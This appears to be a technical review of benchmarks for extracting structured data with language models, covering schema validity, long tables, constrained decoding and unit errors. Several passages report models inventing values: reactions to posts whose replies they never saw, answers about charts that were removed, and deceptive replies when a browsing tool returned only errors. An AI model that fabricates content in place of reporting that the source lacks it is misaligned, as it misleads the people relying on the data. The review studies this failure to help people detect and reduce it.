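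The method did make a large difference for some models. The 3.8-billion-parameter version of Phi-3 had a document score of 0.01 with the schema only in the prompt and about 0.30 when the software also enforced it. Size mattered most among the smallest models. Gemma 3's score rose from 0.10 at 1 billion parameters to 0.49 at 12 billion, but only to 0.52 at 27 billion. Qwen3 scored 0.40 with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.39 with 32 billion. It seems sensible for someone choosing a model to run locally to avoid the very smallest and try more than one prompt.

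Singh and colleagues' April 2026 benchmark varies the source material. It compares 21 models and limits output to 2,048 tokens. A model from the authors' own company, JigsawStack, came sixth overall.

| Source | Records | Best value accuracy | Valid outputs from that model | Highest share of perfect records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 97.2% | 52.6% |
| Scanned and other PDF pages | 209 | 67.2% (Gemma 4 31B) | 99.5% | 13.0% |
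| Meeting transcripts | 115 | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 86.0% | 0.9% or less |

On the Wikipedia passages, half of the models produced valid output at least 97.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 99.97% of the time. But the best model still got about one value in six wrong, and GPT-5.4 returned a perfect record less than half the time.

Every model received checked OCR output for the pages and accurate reference transcripts for the meetings, so the lower scores on these sources do not come from errors in image recognition or speech transcription. The meetings are long conversations between several people, and 98% of their schemas fall into the hardest category, compared with 61% for the Wikipedia passages. A system that had to transcribe the recordings would probably score below 23.7%.

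Strict matching of wording and list position also lowers the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.4% on the meetings under a measure that gives credit for shared words, so many of its answers overlapped with the correct ones without matching them. The answer key itself has errors in an estimated 3% of the Wikipedia records.

Schema violations also affect the rankings, because an invalid output scores zero on all its values. On the PDF pages, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a value accuracy of 55.9%, but only 78.6% of its outputs were valid. Its accuracy among valid outputs was therefore about 71%, compared with about 68% for Gemma 4 31B by the same calculation. Gemma still came first because it followed the schema more reliably.

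Singh and colleagues switched off reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, because they considered it unnecessary when the answers are already in the text. Without it, GPT-5.4's overall value accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points higher than that of the older GPT-4.1. Singh and colleagues infer that progress on reasoning tests has not carried over to extraction. But many of the Wikipedia questions require reasoning, such as whether two film directors mentioned in separate passages have the same nationality, and these results don't show how well newer models would do with reasoning switched on.

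### Rows missing from long lists

In July 2026, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues published a second benchmark called ExtractBench, unrelated to Contextual AI's. It has 370 documents and compares 14 systems, including LlamaIndex's own products. Its value F1 covers all the fields in a document, and a blank field counts as correct if the system leaves it null.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on documents of more than 50 pages. On the long documents, most of the rows it returned were correct (83.7% precision), but it left out most of the rows it should have extracted (26.5% recall). A user who checked a few of the returned rows against the source would have found few errors.

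Long documents were much less difficult when the answer was short. The benchmark includes documents from which the system has to extract a few facts, with a median of 25 pages and 35 values. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on these, the same as on short documents. This supports the February finding that output length matters more than input length.

The gap was widest for tables of more than 1,000 rows. All six models that wrote their answer in a single call scored below 10%, while Claude Code with Opus 4.8 reached 87.8%. These percentages are approximate, since only 12 documents had tables this large. The coding agents had instructions to write a script for large, regular tables, and a script can copy later rows as easily as earlier ones. Being able to write scripts does not guarantee a complete list, since Codex with GPT-5.5 had a recall of 78.6% on long documents.

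By July, some systems handled wide schemas better than they had in February. The July benchmark has 35 documents whose schemas exceed 150 fields, including US tax returns with more than 1,300. Codex with GPT-5.5 returned a record for all 35 and scored 90.3%, and the open-weight model Qwen3.6 35B scored 87.8%. These scores are not directly comparable with the failures on the 369-field filings, because a tax return leaves many fields blank and each correct null earns credit. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for any of the 35, mainly because its service rejected such large schemas, so its average includes zeros for documents it never processed.

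LlamaIndex's most expensive product came first overall with 95.6%, ahead of Codex with 93.6%. The company also built the answer key. For most real documents other than scanned forms, it accepted a value if several extraction systems agreed on it. It had people check the disputed values. An error that all the systems shared could therefore have entered the key.

### Documents made to be hard

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *ExtractBench Pro* that by autumn many extractors scored above 95% on most existing benchmarks. LlamaIndex released this third benchmark in November 2026. It consists of 100 artificial documents with 144,141 values. A program invents the data for each document, draws the document and calculates the correct answers. The documents contain custom definitions, amendments, diagrams, charts and totals that depend on conditions set out many pages away. Some also have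 a hidden text layer that differs from the visible page, for example by having the letter O instead of a zero.

| System | Documents entirely right | Value F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 61% | 93.1% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 96.3% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus Max Effort | 56% | 92.7% |
| Gemini CLI, Hydrogen | 46% | 80.3% |
| Datalab Accurate | 42% | 82.5% |

These five systems, out of 18, extracted the most documents perfectly. LlamaIndex ran a set of pilot systems on each draft document and made the document harder if they did too well. It kept the documents that few or none of the pilot systems could extract perfectly, so the 61% is not an estimate for ordinary paperwork. Some of the pilot systems were also in the final test, where this selection may have put them at a disadvantage against the others. The paper reports one result per system and document, so it cannot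 show how much scores vary between runs. No people took the test for comparison.

The evidence that the documents look realistic is weak. Six volunteers saw a page from a real customer beside a page from the benchmark and had to identify the real one. They succeeded 37.9% of the time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compare this favourably with the 50% expected from guessing, but the volunteers could decline to choose, and every abstention lowers the success rate.

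LlamaIndex has an interest in the results because it sells one of the systems, which came third. The ranking also depended on the time limit of three hours per document, including any retries. With a 30-minute limit, Opus 5.5 would have fallen to 51%, behind both GPT-6 Astra and LlamaExtract.

A separate test with a one-hour limit varied how much the models reasoned. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, the share of documents extracted perfectly rose from 13% to 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 11% to 55% for GPT-6.1 Terra and from 32% to 64% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 64% is higher than any figure in the main results. These documents require more calculation than those of Singh and colleagues, but the size of the gains suggests that scores obtained without reasoning can greatly understate what a model can extract.

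For most of the documents, at least one system got everything right. This was true of 91 documents when counting all 18 systems, and of 84 when counting only the top three. But a user without an answer key would not know which system to trust on which document.

### Errors that come together

GPT-6 Astra's two scores seem hard to reconcile with documents that average more than 1,400 values each. If 3.7% of values were wrong and the errors were scattered at random, hardly any large document would be perfect. A group of smaller documents makes the discrepancy easier to calculate. The group tests conditional aggregation, meaning totals and counts that include only items meeting certain rules. It has 12 documents and 409 values, or about 34 per document, and Astra's average F1 was 89.3%. With independent errors, the chance of a perfect document would be about

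0.893³⁴ ≈ 0.02

or 2%. Astra actually got eight of the 12 documents entirely right, or 66.7%. All of its errors were in the other four, which must have had an average F1 of about 68%.

Some of this clustering could arise because certain documents are harder than others, but a single misreading can also cause errors in many fields. One document in the group reports audience points for television programmes, capped at two points per advertising slot. A programme with 26 points and ten slots therefore contributes only 20. A system that misses the cap makes every total that includes this programme six points too high, and it gets 21 of the document's 35 fields wrong.

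Another document lists an investor's shareholdings, followed by several amendments. Under a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all the earlier tables. The third amendment, on page 30, has the restatement box ticked. A system that ignores this and uses the original table gives one holding as 181,170 instead of 164,865. The same mistake makes 308 of the 3,986 fields wrong. A check that only looked for the number in the document would accept 181,170, because it appears in the original table.

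Zhang, Xu and colleagues calculated these losses from the documents' rules, not from a tested system's errors, but the published scores show a similar pattern. On one affidavit about television advertising, Astra got everything right, while six of the other 17 systems scored 37% and five scored 17%. On a claim for container charges, four systems got everything right and none of the other 14 scored above 38%. Scattered errors would produce a wider spread of scores, so the identical scores make it likely, though not certain, that the systems made the same mistake.

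The cause of the errors is easier to infer in some individual outputs. In a spread-betting account, GPT-6.1 Sol's race points were wrong by exactly one on 29 of 58 lines, which is consistent with confusing decimal odds, which include the stake, with odds to one, which don't. In a patient record, GPT-6 Luna's output contained 91 of 1,277 rows and a note that it included only the first weekly report, so one decision about what to include accounts for all 1,186 missing rows.

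Even when errors cluster, a high cell score doesn't guarantee that most documents are fully correct. On the documents that test interpretation rules, LlamaExtract's Max Effort version averaged an F1 of 99.7% but got only eight of 22 documents entirely right. These documents average about 5,500 values, so a tiny share of wrong cells can put at least one error in most of them.

One correction can repair all the errors that share a cause, whereas unrelated errors must be corrected separately. Applying the cap correctly would fix all 21 wrong fields in the television report. A spot check also works well when one mistake has spoiled most of a document. Three fields chosen at random from that report would include at least one wrong value 94% of the time. In the list of shareholdings, where the mistake affects only 7.7% of the fields, the same check would find a wrong value about 21% of the time.

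## Invented values where the source has none

The extraction errors described so far mostly involve values that are in the document. A schema can also require a value that the document doesn't contain. In the running example, the document gives no headcount for Farrow Mills, and the model wrote 450. If the schema accepts only an integer, the model cannot mark the value as missing without breaking the schema. Constrained decoding prevents it from doing that, so it has to invent a number.

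### How constrained decoding produces a number

Before the model starts writing, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which tokens may come next at any point in the record. After `"employees": `, the grammar for a headcount allows digits but not a quotation mark or the word null. The model computes its probabilities as usual. The software then sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

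p'(t) = p(t) · 1[t allowed] / Z

Here p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, 1[t allowed] is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose that on reaching the headcount the model puts 90% of its probability on the quotation mark that would open "not stated", and the other 10% on digits:

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking (Z = 0.10) |
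|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark, opening "not stated" | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The model is now certain to write a digit. The mask has added no information about Farrow Mills, since 4 is still two and a half times as likely as 2. The finished record contains an ordinary integer and does not include the 90%.

Changing the schema to accept null does not necessarily solve the problem. If the model puts 2% of its probability on null and 8% on digits, rescaling raises these to 20% and 80%. Most of the original probability was on another way of declining, which the grammar still forbids, so the prompt also needs an instruction to use null for "not stated".

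*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to whole answers. If the grammar allows every token of an answer, the answer's new probability is its old one divided by the product of the Z values at each step. No Z is greater than 1, so masking never makes an allowed correct answer less likely, provided that the prompt, the expected format and any preceding reasoning stay the same. If the grammar excludes the correct answer, its probability falls to zero. The correct answer for Farrow Mills is null, which a schema that accepts only integers excludes however good the model is.

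### The same question in prose and in a form

In July 2026 Rana Muhammad Usman published *PhantomFill*, which tests 13 models by varying only the answer format while keeping the input and question the same. In one set, the 40 inputs are social-media posts with counts of likes and replies but without the replies' text. The model has to describe how people reacted, either in prose, in JSON where every field accepts null or "insufficient_evidence", or in JSON where every field requires a real value. Any definite claim about the reaction counts as a fabrication.

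| Model | Prose | JSON with a way to decline | JSON with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of required fields most clearly. In prose, it stated that there was no reply data, but when it had to fill in required fields, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given. Most of the open-weight models already invented a reaction in prose, so required fields could hardly make their answers less accurate. The comparison between prose and JSON is slightly uneven because another language model judged the prose, while a program checked the JSON.

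The 100% figures in the last column are partly a result of the test's design. The sentiment field accepts only a fixed list of categories, none of which means "unknown", so any record that follows the schema contains an invented value. The column measures whether a model will break the schema to avoid inventing something. Haiku broke it in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53, mostly by explaining the problem in prose. A parser would reject those replies, which would keep the false value out of the data but also halt the pipeline.

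In this part of the test, the prompt specified the schema, but no software enforced it. Usman then ran five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding, which makes a refusal in prose impossible. They fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials when the schema had no way to decline, and in 100% when it had one. In about 200 trials with the option available, no model used it for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. The models used it 12 times for the level of controversy, in records where they had already invented everything else. Usman concludes that the models avoid the option where using it would mean giving up an answer. They may simply give it a low probability in those fields, as in the example with null above, and the counts fit either explanation.

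Instructions in the prompt did not reliably reduce fabrication. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. When fields were required, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, but it cut Phi-4's rate from 100% to zero. Each model had only ten trials in this part.

A second set of inputs consisted of 20 customer-support tickets, which recorded the priority and the number of earlier contacts but included no transcript of the call. GPT-5.5 filled in the required category for the customer's mood all 20 times, usually inferring frustration from the other fields. That field was a closed list of categories, which left no room to note that the information was missing. The model invented a complaint three times. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text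 and the model could write that no quote was available. However, a program that counts non-empty quotations will include those notes.

The three Claude models invented nothing about the tickets, although Sonnet had invented reactions to 90% of the posts. A low fabrication rate on one kind of document is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled every required field correctly, so general caution alone does not explain the refusals.

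### Valid records with wrong answers

Schemas can also do damage when an answer exists. In May 2026 Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on short problems, such as two-step arithmetic and working out who holds a key after two swaps. The "tax" is the accuracy that a model loses when software enforces a schema, compared with a prompt that only asks for JSON. Converted to 1,000 answers each, the results were:

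| Outcome | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 120 | 110 |
| Valid but wrong | 495 | 889 |
| Invalid | 385 | about 0 |

Enforcement barely changed the number of usable correct answers. It mainly turned nearly 400 visible failures into wrong answers that passed validation. A team that monitored only the share of valid records would see that share rise from 61.5% to 100% and conclude that the system had improved.

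Ray also reports a larger loss, from 19.7% to 11.0%, when right answers inside broken JSON are counted. In arithmetic, the models found the right answer 32.2% of the time with only a prompt, but 3.3% of their outputs were both right and usable, compared with 5.3% with enforcement. The enforced schema had a field for the answer but no space for working, which probably explains much of the drop. In a smaller trial with four models, adding a field for a rationale raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%, and letting the model solve the problem before putting the answer into JSON raised it to 40.7%.

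Enforcing the output format did not reduce accuracy for every model. SmolLM2, the largest of the three, became more accurate with enforcement because it produced so little valid JSON without it. Qwen2.5-3B, tested separately, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%. Ray tested no larger models, so these results are weak evidence about commercial models.

In a calendar task, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into meeting records. Every record was valid whether or not software enforced the schema, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when it did. One request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo produced a record that a calendar program would accept, with every detail correct except the length, which was 180 minutes.

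Masking alone should not cause this loss. The unenforced records were already valid and mostly right, and Nguyen and colleagues' argument implies that masking cannot make a correct record less likely if the grammar allows it. The grammar may have been narrower than the schema, for example by fixing the spacing or field order, or the two runs may have differed in some other setting. Of the 104 wrong records, 102 had only the duration wrong, which also suggests a specific fault in this setup more than a general loss of ability. The choice of software mattered elsewhere, as SmolLM2's accuracy changed when Ray ran the same schema on a different inference engine. Anyone who switches on enforcement should therefore compare the values before and after, even if the records were already valid.

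### When declining is one of the options

In August 2026, Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, studied what happens when the right answer is to decline and the grammar allows it, using models that choose a software tool for a user's request. Each prompt offered ten tools and told the model to answer "None" if none was suitable. Lee paired each of 200 requests with two lists of tools, one containing the right tool and one for which "None" was the right answer. The models were Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each received the requests in English and in Korean.

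A grammar changes both which tokens a model may write and when it stops. To separate these effects, Lee compared three conditions with identical prompts. In the first, the model could write up to 256 tokens freely. In the second, it had to stop after one line. In the third, it had to write exactly one of the ten names or "None".

All three models picked the right tool more often with the grammar than when writing freely, in both languages. But in four of the six combinations of model and language, the grammar made them worse at declining requests that no tool fit, and it made them clearly better in none. The smallest model correctly declined 65.0% of the English requests when writing freely and 35.5% with the grammar, while its accuracy at picking the right tool rose from 26.0% to 43.0%. Part of the apparent gain in tool choice therefore comes from the models naming a tool more often, whether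 or not one fits.

The same model's results in Korean show how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Stopping after one line reduced correct refusals by 20.0 percentage points, and adding the grammar restored 19.5, for a net change of −0.5. Lee examined the 698 refusals across the study that were wrong with the one-line limit and right with the grammar. In 545 of them (78%), the earlier output had contained no readable answer. None was a correct refusal that the scoring rules had rejected on a technicality. Lee concludes that the grammar repaired the output and did not improve the judgement, though another analysis in the paper cannot rule out that the grammar helped most where the most answers were wrong.

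The proof that masking cannot harm an allowed answer does not cover refusals worded in a way the grammar forbids. A model writing freely may begin a refusal with "There is no suitable tool", but the only refusal the grammar allows is "None". The mask then redistributes the probability of the longer refusal among "None" and the ten tool names, in proportion to what each already had. In an exploratory analysis, the amount of probability the grammar removed made no difference up to about 48%, with a margin from 32% to 52%. Above that, the more it removed, the more often the model lost a correct refusal. In the headcount example, the mask removes 90%, which is well above this threshold.

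### Tests in which enforcement did little harm

Enforcement did little harm in other tests. Singh and colleagues repeated their meeting-transcript test on three models with the same prompt, but also sent the schema to the provider for enforcement. Value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The last column below divides value accuracy by the share of valid outputs, because invalid outputs score zero.

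| Model | Value accuracy | Valid outputs | Approximate accuracy among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% → 27.0% | 86.0% → 95.6% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% → 21.2% | 77.3% → 86.9% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% → 17.3% | 86.9% → 80.8% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Accuracy among valid outputs barely changed, so the headline score changed almost entirely because the number of valid records did. Oddly, GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid records with enforcement. The 2,048-token limit may have cut some off, since a grammar cannot close a record after the model has reached the limit.

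Enforcement lowered validity much more in Ferguson and colleagues' PDF tests. When they repeated all 210 attempts with the providers' own structured-output modes, the number of valid outputs fell from 107 (51%) to 77 (37%). Résumés accounted for 26 of the 30 lost, because every provider rejected a schema that had worked when it was only part of the prompt. Providers support only parts of JSON Schema and reject schemas they consider too complex, in which case the model produces no output.

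Where a provider accepted the schema, the results were mixed, with some large improvements. On research papers, where the GPT models had previously failed because of the long reference lists, GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 6.2% to 51.0% and GPT-5's from zero to 32.3%. Both Claude models fell to zero on the same papers. On credit agreements, GPT-5 dropped from 86.9% to 70.0%, and Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may take a model's attention away from the document. But the other three models that could read the agreements changed by less than four points. GPT-5's drop amounts to 22 fields, about as many as it would lose if two of the ten agreements had failed completely.

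Most of the disagreement between these studies comes from what their schemas allowed the models to output. Singh and colleagues asked questions whose answers were in the transcripts, and their schemas had a place for each answer. The required fields in *PhantomFill* gave the model no way to report that the source had no value. Ray's answer-only schema had no place for the working, and Lee's grammar allowed a refusal only in a form that the model might not have chosen. In the PDF tests, the résumé schema never reached the decoder. Model size may also matter, since Ray and Lee used models of at most 4 billion parameters and the other two groups mostly used large commercial ones.

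Tests that hold everything else constant support this reading. Nguyen and colleagues gave six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters a puzzle about joining the last letters of names and let them reason freely. A second model then extracted the answer from the same reasoning with and without a constraint. The constraint raised accuracy by about three to six percentage points for all six models. *The Format Tax* (Ivan Yee Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), which Lee summarizes, puts the average loss from asking for a format at 3.9 points and the further loss from enforcing it at 1.6. Enforcement itself therefore seems to do little harm on questions that have an answer, but this finding doesn't apply to fields for which the source has no value.

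### Files that never arrived

Sometimes the whole source is missing because an upload failed, a page came through blank or an image link expired. The model then receives only the instructions and the schema. Developers test for this and publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) measured how often the model answered questions about charts after the charts were removed.

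| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chart missing, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Chart missing, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |

The browsing row comes from a related test and gives the rate of deceptive answers. The strict rules were instructions such as to output only an integer. They made no difference to GPT-5.1 but added about 35 points for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 prioritized the instruction over reporting that it had no chart. A sentence in the prompt thus created the same conflict that a required field does. Strictness cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also answered more than half the questions under lenient rules.

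Anthropic calls such errors input hallucinations. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, defines them as cases where the model claims to have tools it wasn't given or invents the content of missing inputs. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the first half of 2026, responded honestly to 91.8% of prompts that referred to missing context and 89.5% of those that asked for an unavailable tool. Mythos Preview scored 93.8% and 84.8%. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the prompts differed and didn't all demand a bare answer. Both companies have since released stronger models.

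A model's answer about a missing image may be correct. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported an experiment in which GPT-5.1 answered visual questions without the images. It scored higher when the prompt did not mention the missing image than when the prompt told it to guess. The wording of a question evidently contains clues that a model can use to write a plausible answer. For the same reason, a record invented from a file name and an email subject could pass a quick check by someone who knows the supplier.

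Missing files are easier to handle than missing values, because ordinary software can detect many of them before it calls the model. It can check that the file opened, that it has pages and that the parser returned text. If 20 invoices in a batch failed to load and a model answered as often as GPT-5.2 did under strict rules, the accounts would gain about 18 invented invoices. Checking file sizes would stop most of them with very little extra work.

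### Schemas that let a model decline

For a single missing value, the simplest change is to let the field be null while still requiring it to appear:

```
"employees": {"type": ["integer", "null"]}
```

Keeping the field required makes it possible to tell whether the model found no headcount or skipped the field. A closed list of categories needs an entry such as "not_stated", and a list of complaints should not have a minimum length. Usman proposes an automatic check that flags every required category field without such an entry. In the ticket test, it would have flagged the field for the customer's mood, where GPT-5.5 invented a value every time.

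Such a field helps only if the model uses it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at least nine trials out of ten, but most of the open-weight models ignored the option and Sonnet rarely took it. The prompt should state what null means and when to use it. Another possibility is to ask for evidence before the value:

```
"employees": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "evidence": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
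    "value": {"type": ["integer", "null"]}
  },
  "required": ["evidence", "value"]
}
```

A model writes fields in order, so it has to quote the sentence that gives the headcount, or write null, before it writes the number. After writing null for the evidence, it should be more likely to write null for the number too. Ray's gain from a rationale field suggests this, but those problems all had answers, so they did not test the effect on invented values. The extra text also makes records longer, and long records fail more often.

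A schema can also allow the model to decline an entire record. In the ticket test, Claude Opus 4.8 ignored the required schema and returned a small JSON object with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. If the schema includes that object as an alternative, software can send the ticket to a person instead of crashing. This works only if the provider accepts schemas with alternatives, and the résumé case shows that this is worth testing first.

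All these designs create an opportunity for omissions, since a model that can decline may do so when the value is on the page. Suppose that an invented value costs F and an omitted one costs O, that the document contains the value with probability q, and that the model reads it correctly if it is there. Filling the field then has an expected cost of (1 − q)F, and writing null costs qO. Filling is cheaper when

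q > F / (F + O)

If an invented headcount does four times as much harm as a missing one, the model should fill the field only when the document is more than 80% likely to give a headcount.

Whether allowing null improves the data depends on how often values are missing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annual reports give no headcount. If the field requires an integer, a model that complies invents 100 numbers. If allowing null reduces this to five but makes the model overlook 2% of the headcounts that exist, the batch has five invented values and 18 omissions, which is clearly better for most purposes. If only five of the 1,000 reports lack a headcount, the same change replaces about five invented values with about 20 omissions, and it is worthwhile only if an invented value does more than four times as much harm as an omission.

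The 2% is an assumption, because none of these studies measures how often a model writes null for a value that the document contains. The complete answers about transcribed tickets came from the schema with required values, so they don't provide this rate either. The trade-off does appear in results on factual questions without documents. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

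To measure the tradeoff of a nullable field, a user can take documents with known values, delete one value from a copy of each, and have the model extract data from both versions using the schema. A number returned for a deleted value is a fabrication, and a null returned for a value present in the original is an omission. The user can then weight the two error rates by how often the value is missing in practice to decide whether the nullable field is worth having for that model and kind of document.

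## Wrong numbers, units and data types

A model can find the right value in a document and still write the wrong number. For example, it can leave out a minus sign or the word "million". Such errors are easy to miss because the result still looks like an ordinary number.

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists many such changes. The researchers, who work for LlamaIndex, made the changes themselves to test scoring methods, so the list shows what can go wrong but not how often. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) uses a made-up invoice with a wrong amount and a wrong date to illustrate a checking method from Goh and Mueller's company, Cleanlab. The table below combines some of these examples with cases from later in this section and a few invented ones.

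| Error | In the source | In the generated cell | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered digit | $1,530.00 | 1530.50 | 50 cents too much |
| Inserted decimal point | 35 | 3.5 | Ten times too small |
| Dropped scale | $150 million | $150 | A million times too small |
| Thousands read as millions | 310,000 (USD thousand) | 310000 (USD million) | A thousand times too large |
| Misread unit | 20 mg/L | 20 g/L | A thousand times too large |
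| Skipped conversion | 0.32 nm | 0.32 Å | Ten times too small |
| Percent for percentage points | Margin rises from 4% to 5% | Up 25 points | 25 times too large |
| Lost parentheses | (1,250) | 1250 | A loss becomes a profit |
| Decimal comma confused with point | 1.250 (German for 1,250) | 1.25 | A thousand times too small |
| Impossible date | February 12, 2024 | 2024-02-31 | No such day |
| Swapped day and month | March 4 | April 3 | A month late |
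| Number stored as text | 120 | "120" | Some software leaves it out of totals |
| Lost leading zeros | 00420 | 420 | Matches no supplier code |
| Null turned into zero | No headcount given | 0 | Unknown becomes none |

Accountants put negative amounts in parentheses, so dropping the parentheses changes the sign. Sometimes only a word gives the sign. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that collects crystal properties from research papers. The pipeline recorded a compressive strain of 0.88% as a positive number, which by convention means that the material was stretched.

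A margin that goes from 4% to 5% rises by one percentage point, or 25%. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about US company filings, groups percentage-point errors with rounding errors as minor but relevant. As the example shows, percentage-point errors can be much larger than rounding errors.

When a number contains both a comma and a point, the last one is the decimal mark. Satriani and colleagues could therefore convert "1.000,5" and "1,000.5" to the same number before scoring. A single mark followed by three digits is ambiguous, and a program that reads only the cell cannot tell whether "1.250" means 1250, as in German notation, or 1.25, as in American notation.

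Swapping a date's day and month can also produce another real date. If software does this to every date in a 365-day year, 221 dates become impossible, 12 stay the same and 132 become other real dates. A check for impossible dates would therefore catch about 63% of the swaps that change the date. Asking a language model to proofread the dates may not help much. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates that researchers had planted.

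### How often models get values and units wrong

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, scored values and units separately. They removed 2,406 numbers from sentences in the annual reports of 453 large US companies, and 16 models had to restore each one using the report's tables. A missing "million" counted as a wrong value. The unit score covered currencies, percent signs and phrases such as "per share". Four of the models scored as follows in August 2025:

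| Model | Value right | Unit right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9% | 42.5% | 37.0% |

Gemini had the most accurate values, but in about 6% of cases it gave the right value with a wrong or missing unit. Llama often left out the scale. Correcting this error alone would raise Llama's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%, so it accounts for about a third of Llama's wrong answers.

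Llama's unit score was 95.3% on a smaller set of 300 numbers from nine companies. Both sets come from the same kind of report, so the drop to 42.5% on the larger set probably has more to do with how the model formatted its answers than with its ability to identify currencies.

Two features of the test may make the scores too high. Zhang, Fu and colleagues kept a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that a model could work it out, which may favour those three models. The scoring also rounds both numbers to the coarser precision of the two, so "$1 billion" counts as a match for "$1.23 billion".

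Models can also fail to convert units when they extract data from scientific papers. In *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted 4,648 entries from 2,125 publications. A lattice constant is the length of a crystal's repeating unit, and the prompt specified ångströms. Typical values are around 3 Å, but 310 entries (6.7%) were below 1 Å. The researchers checked a sample of the papers with unusual values and found that most of the errors occurred because the model had copied values in nanometres (one nanometre is ten ångströms) or picometres without converting them.

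Manoj and colleagues' pipeline uses GPT-4o, an older model. They checked 112 values that it had accepted from three papers, and at least nine (8%) were wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. For example, one paper gave four constants in units of 10⁻¹¹ coulombs per newton. The pipeline kept the numbers unchanged but labelled them as picometres per volt (10⁻¹² coulombs per newton), which made the constants ten times too small. The three papers have dense tables and one is a scan, so the rate for a typical modern paper is probably lower.

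*From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) reports better results from 30 materials-science papers with 11,967 data points. Scores for most papers were above 90%. The errors were mainly omissions and small discrepancies from rounding or unit conversion.

By November 2026 the best systems read tables well. Doulcet and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a table score of 94.1 out of 100 and LlamaIndex's best parser 94.6. The scale is designed so that one wrong number takes at least ten points off an otherwise correct page. The scores also cover headings and layout, so they do not measure how often numbers are wrong.

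### Why models write wrong numbers

One possible cause of wrong numbers is the way software splits them into tokens. Many models use blocks of up to three digits, counted from the left. The number 12742 then becomes 127 and 42, while 12,742 becomes 12, a comma and 742, so the model has to learn that the two sequences represent the same number. A two-digit number is a single token, so a model that writes 57 for 75 has chosen one wrong token rather than swapped two digits. The numbers 310 and 310000 also differ by only one token, 000.

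It is unclear how many errors tokenization causes. When Satriani and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write out the underlying data for code to filter, it scored 0.530 on purely numerical answers and 0.464 on purely textual ones. Tokenization therefore does not stop a large model from recalling numbers approximately, but the test accepted numbers within 10% of the correct value, so it could miss errors in the later digits.

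Scale errors have a more obvious cause, a missing or misread unit. A report usually states the unit once, in a heading such as "in thousands of dollars" or in a footnote, which may be pages away from the cell. If a parser separates the unit from the cell, the model receives only the digits. Misreading one heading can also give a whole column the wrong scale. In the running example, Corvane Shipping's 310000 could come from an appendix that reports in thousands.

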